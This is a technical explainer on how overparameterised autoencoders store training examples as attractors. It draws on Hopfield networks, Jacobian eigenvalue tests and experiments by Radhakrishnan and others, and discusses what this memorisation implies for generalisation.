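# Overparameterised networks as associative memories, and what this implies for generalisation

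## What it means for a network to store a pattern

An associative memory returns a stored pattern when given a damaged or partial copy of it. In the physicist John Hopfield's example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the full citation of a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and an ideal memory should retrieve it even if the name is misspelled "Vannier". Researchers have built such systems deliberately since the 1960s. More recently, they have also found them in ordinary neural networks that were not designed as memories.

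A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input, such as a photograph. A big autoencoder could score perfectly by passing every input straight through, but big autoencoders often learn to do something else. If the output is repeatedly fed back in as the next input, the sequence tends to stop at one of the training photographs, even when it began with a damaged copy. The network has become an associative memory of its training set. What that implies for inputs outside the training set is much less clear.

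### Perfect fit and good prediction

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Interpolation means fitting every training example with zero error. Generalisation means performing well on new data from the same source as the training set. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, the usual measure is the share of new test examples they label correctly.

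Until fairly recently, most statisticians would have advised against interpolating, or fitting the training data exactly. Their reasoning came from statistical learning theory, which studies when a model's error on a sample is a fair guide to its error in general. The theory's central results bound the difference between the two errors, and the bound gets weaker as the family of functions the model can express gets more flexible. A very flexible family can fit noise as easily as signal, so statisticians took a perfect fit as a sign that the model had fitted noise.

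In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network able to memorise random labels can still generalise when trained on true ones. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one and changed nothing else. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve with ten categories. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and over a million images, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

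The architecture, its size and the training procedure were the same in the run that scored 85.75% and the run that scored 9.78%, so any explanation of the 85.75% must also involve the data. The usual methods for discouraging overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, do not account for the difference either. Zhang and colleagues did not use them in the 85.75% run, and adding them raised the score only to about 89%.

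Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the classical theorems remain true but guarantee nothing about these networks, which don't meet their conditions. The most popular alternative explanation is that gradient descent finds a simple function among the many that fit the data. For linear models there is a proof of something like this: of all the exact fits, training finds the one whose weights have the smallest overall size. Sterkenburg and colleagues reasonably object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single function with good prediction, so the appeal to simplicity takes the place of a proof. A more modest project is to look at which functions training actually picks. Autoencoders are well suited to this because one can watch what they do to an input over repeated passes.

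Zhang and colleagues wrote that their networks could memorise an entire dataset, and much of the literature also uses "memorise" to mean interpolation. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, use the word in a stronger sense, to mean storing the training examples so that they can be recovered from the network. The classifier trained on scrambled labels does not obviously meet this definition. Given a training image, it returns the label it learned for that image, but a person who has only the network has no evident way to recover either the images or the labels.

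### Fixed points, attractors and a test

Let f be the function that a trained autoencoder computes. It turns a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list of d numbers, so we can feed its output back in as input.

A fixed point is an input that f returns unchanged, f(x) = x. An autoencoder that interpolates its training data has every training example as a fixed point, almost by definition. In practice the match is approximate, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues found it essential to train until the loss was at or below 10⁻⁸.

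A fixed point p is an attractor if, for every starting point x in some region around p, the sequence f(x), f(f(x)), f(f(f(x))) and so on converges to p. The basin of attraction of p is the set of all starting points whose sequences converge to p. If p is a stored photograph, applying f repeatedly to a damaged copy in its basin recovers the original.

Whether a fixed point p is an attractor depends on the Jacobian J at p, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. If an input differs from p by a small error δ, the error becomes roughly Jδ after one pass through the network and Jᵏδ after k passes. Whether it grows or shrinks in the long run depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions. (Some eigenvalues may be complex, which means J also rotates vectors.) If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in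 absolute value, every small error eventually shrinks to zero and p is an attractor. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, errors along that direction grow and p is not an attractor. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the eigenvalues don't determine whether p is an attractor.

This standard result about repeated maps holds for any differentiable f, but it is purely local, so it gives no information about how large the basin is.

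A network can fit a training example exactly without making it an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and a single training example, infinitely many settings of the weights do this. They also give a rough argument that attractors should be very rare. A training example is an attractor if all d eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian at that example are below 1 in absolute value. If each eigenvalue is as likely to fall above 1 as below, the chance that all of them fall below is 1 in 2ᵈ, and d is 12,288 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. This argument is probably unreliable, because the eigenvalues are not independent and depend heavily on the overall scale of the weights. For example, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) argue in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* that the Jacobian of a wide two-layer network of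 S-shaped units, before any training, shrinks every direction to about half its length or less.

### Two training points on a line

A one-dimensional example is enough to show the difference. Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and 1, and the network is trained to return each unchanged.

The identity, f(x) = x, does this perfectly. So does f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, which gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 at 1 and (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 at −1. The two functions agree on all the training data.

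Now start both at 0.2 and iterate. The identity gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 for ever. The cubic gives

0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943, 0.995, …

and closes in on 1. Somebody who had the cubic but had lost the training set could get it back by trying a few starting points and seeing where they end up. With the identity this is hopeless, because every number is a fixed point and the two training points look like all the others. Both functions interpolate. Only the cubic memorises.

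In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope. The cubic's slope is (3 − 3x²)/2, which is 0 at both training points, well below the limit of 1. This makes the final approach quick, with the remaining error falling from 0.057 to 0.005 to about 0.00003. The cubic has another fixed point at 0, where the slope is 1.5, so 0 repels. Numbers slightly above 0 move towards 1, and numbers slightly below it move towards −1. The identity has slope exactly 1 everywhere, so the test cannot decide, but every point is fixed and therefore none attracts its neighbours.

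The function f(x) = x³ also fits both training points exactly, but its slope at each of them is 3, so both repel. Iterating from 0.9, which is close to a training point, gives 0.729, 0.387, 0.058 and so on towards 0. So 0 is an attractor, even though it was not in the training set. An attractor that is not a training point is called a spurious state.

Repeatedly applying (3x − x³)/2 leads to the nearest training example from nearby starting points, but often not from points further out. Every starting point between 0 and √3 (about 1.73) ends at 1. Starting at 2, which is nearer to 1 than to −1, leads to exactly −1 in a single pass. From starting points beyond √5 (about 2.24), the values grow without limit.

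Which of the two functions generalises better depends on the measure. The common measure for autoencoders is reconstruction error on new inputs, on which the identity does better. It returns 0.2 for 0.2, while the cubic is off by 0.096 after one pass and by 0.8 in the limit. On this basis, Jiang and Pehlevan treat attractors as a failure to learn the identity, and so as a failure to generalise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues question this measure because the identity scores perfectly without any training. They suggest measuring instead whether the network maps damaged training examples back to the originals. By that measure the cubic does better and the identity scores zero.

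### The Hopfield network

Storing patterns as attractors is much older than the work on autoencoders. Hopfield introduced the classic model in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), using mathematics from the physics of magnets.

A Hopfield network has N units, each of which takes one of two values. Hopfield used 0 and 1. Most later authors use −1 and +1, among them Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, and that version is easier to follow. A pattern is a string of N such values. To store P patterns, written ξ¹ up to ξᴾ, set the strength of the connection between units i and j to

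J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

where the sum runs over the patterns, and leave out connections from a unit to itself. Each pattern adds 1/N to the connection if units i and j have the same value in it, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. People call this the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. There is no gradual training. The patterns go straight into the formula. And the connections come out symmetric: J_ij equals J_ji.

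To retrieve a pattern, the network starts with its units set to the damaged copy. It then updates one unit at a time, setting unit i to the sign of its total input from the others, h_i = Σ_j J_ij x_j, or leaving it unchanged if that sum is zero. The updates continue until no unit would change.

Why should this ever stop? Hopfield's answer was the energy, a number that depends on the state of the whole network:

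E = −½ Σ_ij J_ij x_i x_j

When unit k updates, only the terms of E that contain x_k can change. Because the connections are symmetric, these terms sum to −x_k h_k, where h_k does not depend on x_k. The update gives x_k the same sign as h_k, which makes the sum −|h_k|, the lower of its two possible values. The energy therefore never rises, and it falls whenever a unit flips. N units have only 2ᴺ states, so the energy cannot keep falling forever, and the network eventually stops changing.

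In a five-unit network that stores only the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1), flipping the sign of the first unit gives the state (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1), which has energy −0.4. The first unit's total input from the others is 0.8, which is positive, so it flips back to 1. This restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy to −2. If three units are flipped instead of one, the network settles at (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1), the stored pattern with every sign reversed. That state also has energy −2, because reversing all the signs leaves every product x_i x_j unchanged.

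Reversed patterns are the mildest kind of spurious state. Others are mixtures of stored patterns. For example, if each unit takes the value it has in the majority of three stored patterns, the resulting state is often stable too. In one simulation, Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its reverse, another 5% ended very close to one, and the remaining 10% ended in what he described as "stable states of no obvious meaning". He also tested recall from corrupted patterns. When the starting state differed from a stored pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. When it differed in twelve units, the network did so only about 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

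Five patterns in 30 units is about the most that Hopfield found such a network could hold before errors in recall became severe. Every stored pattern contributes to every connection, so the patterns interfere with one another. When they are random and few compared with N, the interference mostly cancels out. As more patterns are added, it stops cancelling and recall eventually breaks down. A Hopfield network has a limited capacity, which is the largest number of patterns that a memory of a given size can store and retrieve.

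### Memory without an energy function

An iterated autoencoder also stores and retrieves patterns, but its values are real numbers instead of two fixed settings. It learns the patterns by gradient descent on the copying error, without a storage formula, and its weights do not have to be symmetric. Radhakrishnan and colleagues emphasise that storage and retrieval come from training, without an energy function to construct or minimise.

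Without an energy that falls at every step, an autoencoder applied repeatedly to its own output may cycle or wander and never settle. Hopfield's guarantee of convergence also depends on updating one unit at a time, whereas an autoencoder always updates all its values together. For example, if a two-unit Hopfield network stores the pattern (1, 1), starts from (1, −1) and updates both units together, its state alternates between (−1, 1) and (1, −1) forever.

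Some autoencoders do have an energy function. *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* (Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic, 2015) shows that the displacements f(x) − x, the arrows from each input to its reconstruction, all follow the slope of a single energy landscape exactly when the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere in the region. This is always true of a network with one hidden layer that uses the same weights to encode and decode. It need not be true if the weights are separate, although training seems to push the network towards symmetry. Im and colleagues trained autoencoders with 500 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. These scored between 95% and 99% on a measure of symmetry where a random matrix would score about 50%, which is close to the exact symmetry the theorem requires but does not reach it.

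The one-dimensional example cannot show any of this, because a matrix with a single entry is always symmetric. The function (3x − x³)/2 does have an energy in the sense of Im and colleagues, x⁴/8 − x²/4, with its two lowest points at −1 and 1. Even so, a sequence that starts at √5 jumps back and forth between √5 and −√5 for ever, because each full step overshoots the valley. It takes two dimensions to get an attractor without a landscape of this kind. Consider a map that turns every point a quarter-circle about the origin and halves its distance from it. Both eigenvalues have absolute value ½, so the origin attracts, yet the Jacobian is not symmetric. The points spiral in, and arrows that spiral cannot all point down one slope. (The distance from the origin does fall at every pass, so one could call that an energy after the fact. But to write it down you already have to know where the attractor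 is.)

Hopfield found in 1982 that a network can store memories without symmetric connections. When he made the connections one-way, errors became more common but the network still produced stable memories. With entirely random asymmetric connections, most runs still settled, and the rest alternated between two states or wandered within a small region. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, treat memories with an energy function as a special subclass of a wider class of systems. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, proposes defining an associative memory by its basins of attraction, whether or not an energy function produces them. That seems the better definition, if only because most modern networks don't have symmetric weights.

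Results about Hopfield networks, including the well-known ones about capacity, do not automatically carry over to autoencoders, because their proofs use the energy, the storage formula, or both. To check whether a trained autoencoder stores its training examples, one has to compute the Jacobian at each example and look at its eigenvalues. Even if every example passes, this check does not show how far each basin reaches or whether there are spurious states elsewhere.

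## How trained autoencoders store their examples and give them back

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran this eigenvalue check on autoencoders that they had trained with a plain loss, the squared difference ‖f(x) − x‖² summed over the training examples. Some older kinds of autoencoder have a loss that explicitly pulls outputs towards the training data. A denoising autoencoder learns to undo noise in its inputs, and a contractive autoencoder has a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. The plain loss has no such pull, so if training examples still become attractors, the cause must lie in the combination of network, data and gradient descent.

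### Five hundred photographs

The main experiment used 500 photographs from ImageNet-64, a collection of colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. The network had ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, which gave it roughly 35 million weights, while the photographs contained about 6 million pixel values. Training used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and continued until the mean squared error was at most 10⁻⁸. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error is then about 0.0001.

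Training for so long brings the attractors closer to the training images. Suppose the network returns a training image x with a small error e, and the Jacobian multiplies errors in that direction by λ. The fixed point is then about e/(1 − λ) away from x. With λ = 0.99, that is a hundred times e, so a network trained for less time can have an attractor that is near a training image but visibly different from it.

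After training the autoencoder, Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed its Jacobian at each of the 500 images and found that every eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value. Under the coin-flip odds from the previous section, we would expect none of the images to meet this condition, so gradient descent evidently does not pick arbitrarily among the functions that fit the data.

To test recall, the experimenters damaged training images with random noise, or covered parts of them with squares of various colours and sizes, then ran each image through the network and fed the output back in until it settled. They counted an image as recovered only if the final error was below 10⁻⁷. Even with half of the image corrupted, the network recovered the original much more often than chance, though this is a low bar, since picking a stored image at random would succeed once in 500 tries. Two of the damaged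 images they display settled on a different training photograph with similar content.

To look for spurious states in the ImageNet network, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started it from 40,000 ImageNet-64 test images, 10,000 images of uniform random noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. They found no attractors apart from the training images. If more than about one test image in 13,000 led to a spurious state, 40,000 attempts would very probably have found one. Spurious states could still exist if their basins are tiny or lie in regions that neither photographs nor these kinds of noise reach.

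Two further networks, each with ten layers of 2,048 units, also stored all of their examples. One held 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and the other held 1,000 black-and-white images from CIFAR10. The MNIST network shows why an autoencoder should not be judged by a single pass. In one pass, it returned near-copies of 58,000 digits from outside its training set, with an average error of 0.0135. Feeding each output back in enough times turned it into one of the 2,000 stored digits.

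Other networks need only one pass to return a stored example. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 14 layers of 128 units on 20 digit images, and it mapped arbitrary images directly to one of the 20. Close to an attractor, how fast the error shrinks depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian there. If that eigenvalue is 0.99, halving a small error takes about 69 passes, while at 0.02 a single pass removes about 98% of it.

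### Other recipes

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether attractors also arise under other training setups. They kept the same network of 11 hidden layers with 256 units each and the same training set of 100 black-and-white CIFAR10 images, but varied the optimiser, the range of the random starting weights and the nonlinearity, which is the function that each unit applies to its total input. They report that attractors arose in every setting where training reached a low enough loss.

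Storing some images as attractors is a much weaker result than storing 500 out of 500. In the comparison of optimisers, 24 of the 30 combinations of optimiser and nonlinearity reached the target loss, but only five of those stored all 100 images. With cos x − x, the nonlinearity in the ImageNet network, Adam stored 100 images, plain gradient descent stored 5, and gradient descent with momentum stored 2. The nonlinearity mattered about as much as the optimiser. Adam stored all 100 images with either of two unusual trigonometric functions, but only 38 with ReLU, a very common nonlinearity that replaces negative inputs with zero. RMSprop, which also adapts its step sizes, did best overall and stored 97 images with ReLU.

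These counts are rougher than those in the main experiment. Plain gradient descent could not reach a training error of 10⁻⁸ within a million passes over the data, so this comparison used a looser target of 10⁻⁵, at which a training image is only approximately a fixed point.

The starting weights also affected how many images the network stored when it was trained with Adam to the strict target. With the SELU nonlinearity, it stored 78 images when the weights started between −0.01 and 0.01, and 13 when they started between −0.15 and 0.15. Smaller starting weights generally gave more attractors, but the opposite happened with cos x − x, where the network stored 26 images with the smallest range and all 100 with each of the three largest. Of the 28 settings in this comparison that converged, only those three stored every image.

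Training a large autoencoder on examples does not necessarily make them attractors. The low counts show that ordinary training runs can interpolate 100 images while memorising only a few. They are also evidence against the coin-flip odds, under which even two attractors out of 100 would be extremely unlikely.

Spurious states did appear in this smaller setting. The networks that had them used SELU, the default initial weights and a learning rate of 0.1. In the sweep, SELU networks of the same shape stored only 10 to 18 of the 100 images when trained by gradient descent or its variants. If 80 or 90 training images are not attractors, sequences that start near them must end up elsewhere, and it is not very surprising that some stop at an image outside the training set. The clean result for the ImageNet network is probably due in part to all of its training images being attractors.

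Convolutional networks can store examples too, but they need enough layers for information to cross the image. Each output pixel of a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the input. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, information travels one pixel per layer, so it needs s − 1 layers to cross an image s pixels wide. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2018 that a linear convolutional autoencoder with fewer layers than this cannot memorise arbitrary images, however many filters each layer has. U-Nets are convolutional networks that shorten this distance by shrinking the image between layers. One U-Net stored ten CIFAR10 images with largest eigenvalues between 0.02 and 0.21, and another stored 100 ImageNet images of 32 by 32 pixels.

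### Depth and width

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected autoencoders of 21 different shapes, each on 100 MNIST digits, to see how network size affects storage. The table gives the number of digits that became attractors.

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
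| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 26 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

With one hidden layer, no digit became an attractor at any of the three widths. In deeper networks, extra width makes more digits attractors, as the row for 11 layers shows, but in this range it never makes up for having too few layers.

The number of parameters does not explain the pattern either. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units has about 800,000 weights, and it stored nothing. The network with 31 layers of 128 units has fewer, about 690,000, but stored 92 digits. The network with six layers of 512 units has about 2.1 million and stored 12. All of these networks have far more weights than the 78,400 pixel values they had to fit, so being overparameterised in this sense is a poor predictor of whether an autoencoder memorises.

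The table stops at 512 units, so it doesn't rule out attractors in wider networks with a single hidden layer. Jiang and Pehlevan found that extremely wide networks of S-shaped units can have attractors under certain conditions, which the next section discusses.

The changes in the eigenvalues fit these counts. As networks got deeper and wider, the most common value of the largest eigenvalue at a training example moved towards zero. Among the top 1% of eigenvalues, depth lowered the typical value and width reduced the spread. Both changes make it easier for examples to be attractors, since one eigenvalue above 1 is enough to prevent it. Although larger networks can represent more functions that fit the data and behave wildly between examples, the functions that training found were flatter around the examples.

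### Playing back a sequence

A small change to the loss makes a network store images in order. The network learns to map each image to the next one in a list, and the last image to the first, instead of mapping each image to itself. Repeatedly feeding its output back in then produces the images in a loop.

The loop works as a memory only if it attracts nearby starting points, as a single stored image does. Reversing the sign of the cubic from the previous section gives a small example. The function f(x) = −(3x − x³)/2 sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. Repeatedly applying f from 0.2 gives −0.296, 0.431, −0.607, 0.798, −0.943 and so on, approaching the alternation between −1 and 1. Such a loop is called a stable limit cycle.

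Loops have an eigenvalue test too. In a loop of n images, n passes bring each image back to itself, so each image is a fixed point of the n-fold map. The Jacobian of that map is the product of the n Jacobians around the loop. The loop attracts if all the eigenvalues of the product are below 1 in absolute value.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network of 16 layers with 1,024 units on 389 frames of the Disney cartoon *Steamboat Willie*. When started from random noise, it reproduced all the frames in order. Another network stored two loops of ten handwritten digits, one counting up from 0 to 9 and one counting down. The loops cannot share an image because the network's only input is the current image, so the 3 that leads to a 4 must be a different handwritten 3 from the one that leads to a 2. The largest eigenvalues for the ten-step maps were 0.0034 and 0.0033, which means that errors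 shrank on average to about 0.57 of their previous size at each step.

Sequences can also be easier to store than separate images. The experimenters arranged 100 MNIST digits in five ways, from 100 separate images to a single loop of 100. The table gives the number of digits that three of the network shapes they tried recovered.

| Arrangement of the 100 digits | 1 layer of 512 units | 6 layers of 512 units | 16 layers of 128 units |
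|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate images | 0 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 loops of 5 | 55 | 100 | 15 |
| 10 loops of 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 loops of 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 loop of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The single hidden layer of 512 units stored none of the digits separately but held all of them as one loop, apparently because a loop has to pass a weaker test. When a network stores images separately, each of the 100 Jacobians has to pass. In a loop, only the product of the Jacobians has to pass, so steps that shrink errors can compensate for steps that enlarge them. Suppose that 99 steps each reduce an error to 0.9 of its size and one step multiplies it by 1,000. The image at that one step would not be an attractor if stored separately, but a full round of the loop still reduces the error to about 3% of its original size.

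Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of separate one-layer networks, each trained on one of the steps, starting from special weights. There, the chain's largest eigenvalue is exactly the product of the factors for the steps. In the experiment, one network learns all the steps, and an error can change direction between them, so the factors need not multiply. The theorem makes the effect plausible but does not predict the numbers in the table.

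The same argument implies that the whole loop is lost if the product fails the test, as the last column shows. With 128 units per layer, separate storage kept 22 digits at 16 layers and 56 at 21 layers, while the single loop kept none at either depth. Sequences are the more efficient form of storage at the two larger widths, but for narrow networks this depends on the depth. Longer loops do not always help either, as the drop from 55 to 0 in the first column shows.

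### Later tests by other groups

Salvatori, Song and colleagues (2021) later repeated the basic experiment, with mixed results, in *Associative Memories via Predictive Coding*, which used autoencoders as a baseline for a new memory system. Autoencoders with a single hidden layer of fewer than 1,024 units restored no noisy images from Tiny ImageNet, another set of 64 by 64 photographs, which agrees with the top row of the size table. But ten-layer autoencoders with the settings that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had published, trained on 500 images, restored 72% of them from half of their pixels and 48% from a quarter.

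This test was easier than the original because Salvatori and colleagues reset the known pixels to their correct values after every pass and accepted an error of up to 0.001. Even so, the autoencoders failed to retrieve more than a quarter of the images.

Part of the trouble may be that basins differ greatly in size. In another test by Salvatori and colleagues, autoencoders learned 25 images joined to captions and then had to complete each image from its caption alone. They recovered only two images correctly. Most runs ended at the wrong stored image, and the researchers concluded that some attractors are stronger than others. An eigenvalue check at the training examples would not reveal these differences.

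The most informative re-test is in *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023). Abitbul and Dar trained a U-Net on 50 photographs of house numbers to a loss of 10⁻⁸, then erased many pixels from each photograph. For one pattern of missing pixels, plain iteration recovered only 4% of the photographs, while their method recovered 78% from the same kind of network.

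The method alternates between applying the autoencoder and correcting the result against the damaged copy. The missing pixels are not known in advance, so the method treats a pixel as erased if its current reconstruction is more than twice as bright as the damaged copy. It then pulls the remaining pixels back towards their known values and continues. Abitbul and Dar also tried the method on photographs from outside the training set and recovered none of them to the same accuracy, which suggests that it relies on what the network has stored and not just on a general ability to fill gaps in photographs.

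Plain iteration returned 4% of the photographs, but most of the others were still stored in the network. A researcher who relied on iteration alone would have badly underestimated the memorisation. The same error could affect anyone who uses the attractor test to argue that a network has not memorised its data.

The improved method still recovers more images than plain iteration when there is more data and the training loss is higher. With 25,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 20-layer network and a loss of 10⁻⁴, plain iteration approximately recovered between 0.8% and 7.6% of the images, depending on which pixels were missing, while the improved method recovered between 45% and 57%. But every method that Abitbul and Dar tried failed when the training loss was high enough, so their results do not suggest that the training set can be recovered from every autoencoder.

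Most autoencoders used in practice pass the input through a narrow middle layer, called a bottleneck. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with bottlenecks of 2 to 512 units and iterated them. These networks also had attractors, but the attractors were not always training images. They closely resembled training images when the bottleneck had 2 to 16 units. As the bottleneck widened, the resemblance weakened and the networks got better at reproducing new images.

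Fumero and colleagues therefore treat a stored training example as one type of attractor, and they describe the assumptions of the earlier work as strong. In their networks, memorisation comes from a tight constraint rather than spare capacity: a bottleneck of k units leaves the Jacobian with at most k non-zero eigenvalues, so errors in all other directions disappear in one pass. Their measure is much more lenient than the test for the ImageNet network. It scores how similar an attractor is to the nearest training image, so a generic handwritten 7 could score well without being a copy of any particular 7.

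In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) applied the feedback test to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained one on CIFAR10 with extra copies of some images. When they ran the denoiser repeatedly on its own output at a fixed noise level, images that occurred eight or more times in the training set stayed in place, while images that occurred once drifted away.

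## Why training creates attractors, and when it fails to

The plain copying loss does not require the network to restore damaged examples to the originals, so any explanation of attractors has to follow how gradient descent changes the weights. These changes can be solved exactly for a few simple networks. The solutions explain much about which examples become attractors, but they cover only networks far simpler than the ten-layer network that stored 500 photographs.

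### Linear networks

The simplest autoencoder multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, f(x) = Ax, with no nonlinearity. Let S be the sum of the matrices x xᵀ over the training examples, and let I be the identity matrix. A step of gradient descent with step size γ changes A to A + γ(I − A)S. If A starts at zero, then after t steps

A = I − (I − γS)ᵗ

The network multiplies an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s by 1 − (1 − γs)ᵗ. If some example has a component in that direction, s is positive, and the factor approaches 1 during training for small enough γ. Otherwise, s is zero and the factor stays at 0. The network therefore converges to the projection onto the span of the examples, which is the set of all their weighted sums. This projection leaves any vector in the span unchanged and maps any vector perpendicular to it to zero.

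For example, if the only training example is (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48) after one pass and stays there, at 0.6 times the training example. If the network trained on two photographs, an equal blend of them is also a fixed point. The Jacobian of a linear map is its matrix A at every input. Here A has eigenvalue 1 along the span and 0 elsewhere, so no training example is an attractor. In 2018, Radhakrishnan and colleagues described this projection as memorisation. It does not meet the stricter definition, because someone with only the network can find the span but cannot tell which of its points were the examples.

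Stopping early does not help, because the factors along the span are then slightly below 1. Repeated passes shrink every input to zero, so the only attractor is the blank image. Large starting weights do not help either. Gradient descent changes only how A acts on the span, so A still acts as the starting matrix outside it and scrambles errors there instead of removing them.

A network with two attractors must stretch distances somewhere between them. If a network never increases the distance between two inputs, and training examples a and b are both fixed points, then it must map their midpoint to a point no further from a or b than the midpoint is. The only such point is the midpoint itself, so it is also a fixed point. The same argument applies to every other point on the line between a and b, so neither example is an attractor. The cubic with attractors at −1 and 1 stretches distances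 around 0, where its slope is 1.5. A linear network has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it cannot shrink errors near the examples and also stretch distances between them.

This argument also rules out some nonlinear networks. Abitbul and Dar prove that all the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 in a certain type of autoencoder with one hidden layer. This autoencoder uses the same weights to encode and decode, its weight matrix never lengthens a vector, and its units never have a slope above 1. Because the Jacobian is also symmetric, such a network never increases a distance, so it cannot hold two training examples as attractors. Fumero and colleagues argue that most neural networks are contractive, meaning they shrink distances, and that attractors follow naturally. Contraction may well explain why a network has an attractor somewhere, but it cannot be the whole explanation for a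 separate attractor at each of 500 photographs, because a map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed proportion has exactly one fixed point.

### One example, solved exactly

Radhakrishnan and colleagues worked out what training does to a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and one training example x, scaled to length 1. The network is

f(z) = W₁ φ(W₂ z)

where W₂ turns the input into k numbers, φ is the nonlinearity, and W₁ turns the results into an output. The calculation rests on two invariants, which are properties that gradient descent preserves.

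Suppose the starting weights have the form W₁ = x uᵀ and W₂ = v xᵀ, where u and v are lists of k numbers. Every output is then a multiple of x, and so is the error x − f(x). The gradient descent updates therefore have the same form as the weights, so the weights keep that form throughout training. Suppose also that the entries of u start equal to one another, as do the entries of v. All the hidden units then receive identical updates, so the entries within each list stay equal.

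Under these two conditions, only two numbers change during training, however many weights the network has. Writing u and v for the common entries, the network becomes

f(z) = k u φ(v s) x

where s = xᵀz measures how much of x the input contains. The network copies x exactly when k u φ(v) = 1, and many pairs of u and v satisfy this. Which pair training reaches depends on how u and v move. With very small steps, they follow

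du/dt = (1 − k u φ(v)) φ(v)

dv/dt = (1 − k u φ(v)) u φ′(v)

The bracket is the remaining error and appears in both equations. Dividing one equation by the other cancels it and leaves u du = (φ(v)/φ′(v)) dv. Integrating from the starting values u₀ and v₀ gives

(u² − u₀²)/2 = ∫ φ(z)/φ′(z) dz, from z = v₀ to z = v

So u and v travel along a fixed curve, and training stops where the curve meets the condition k u φ(v) = 1.

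The Jacobian at x is now easy to compute. The network ignores every direction perpendicular to x, so all eigenvalues but one are zero. The remaining eigenvalue is k u φ′(v) v, and since k u φ(v) = 1, it equals

λ = φ′(v) v / φ(v)

This ratio is the percentage change in φ(v) when v changes by 1%. The example attracts if a 1% change in v changes φ(v) by less than 1%. For a linear unit, φ(z) = z, the ratio is always 1, which agrees with the linear case.

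Take the sigmoid, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, with two hidden units and starting values u = v = 1. Before training, the network returns about 1.46x when given x. For the sigmoid, φ/φ′ is 1 + eᶻ, so the two conditions become

(u² − 1)/2 = v + eᵛ − 1 − e

u = (1 + e⁻ᵛ)/2

The solution is u ≈ 0.697 and v ≈ 0.929, which gives λ ≈ 0.263, so a small error along x shrinks to about a quarter of its size at each pass. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained this network by gradient descent, and the result agreed with the calculation to three decimal places. Starting from an input of all zeros, the trained network's successive outputs are 0.697, 0.916, 0.977 and 0.994 times x. Every other input also converges to x, because the function that takes s to its next value has only one fixed point.

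The formula also shows that extra width can strengthen the attraction. With φ(z) = e²ᶻ and starting values that satisfy u₀² = v₀, λ is 0.6 for one hidden unit, 0.28 for two and 0.16 for three. The network with one hidden unit has a second fixed point at about 2.57x, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that x is the only one in this case. The second point repels, so it is not a spurious state, but inputs with a component along x larger than this grow without limit.

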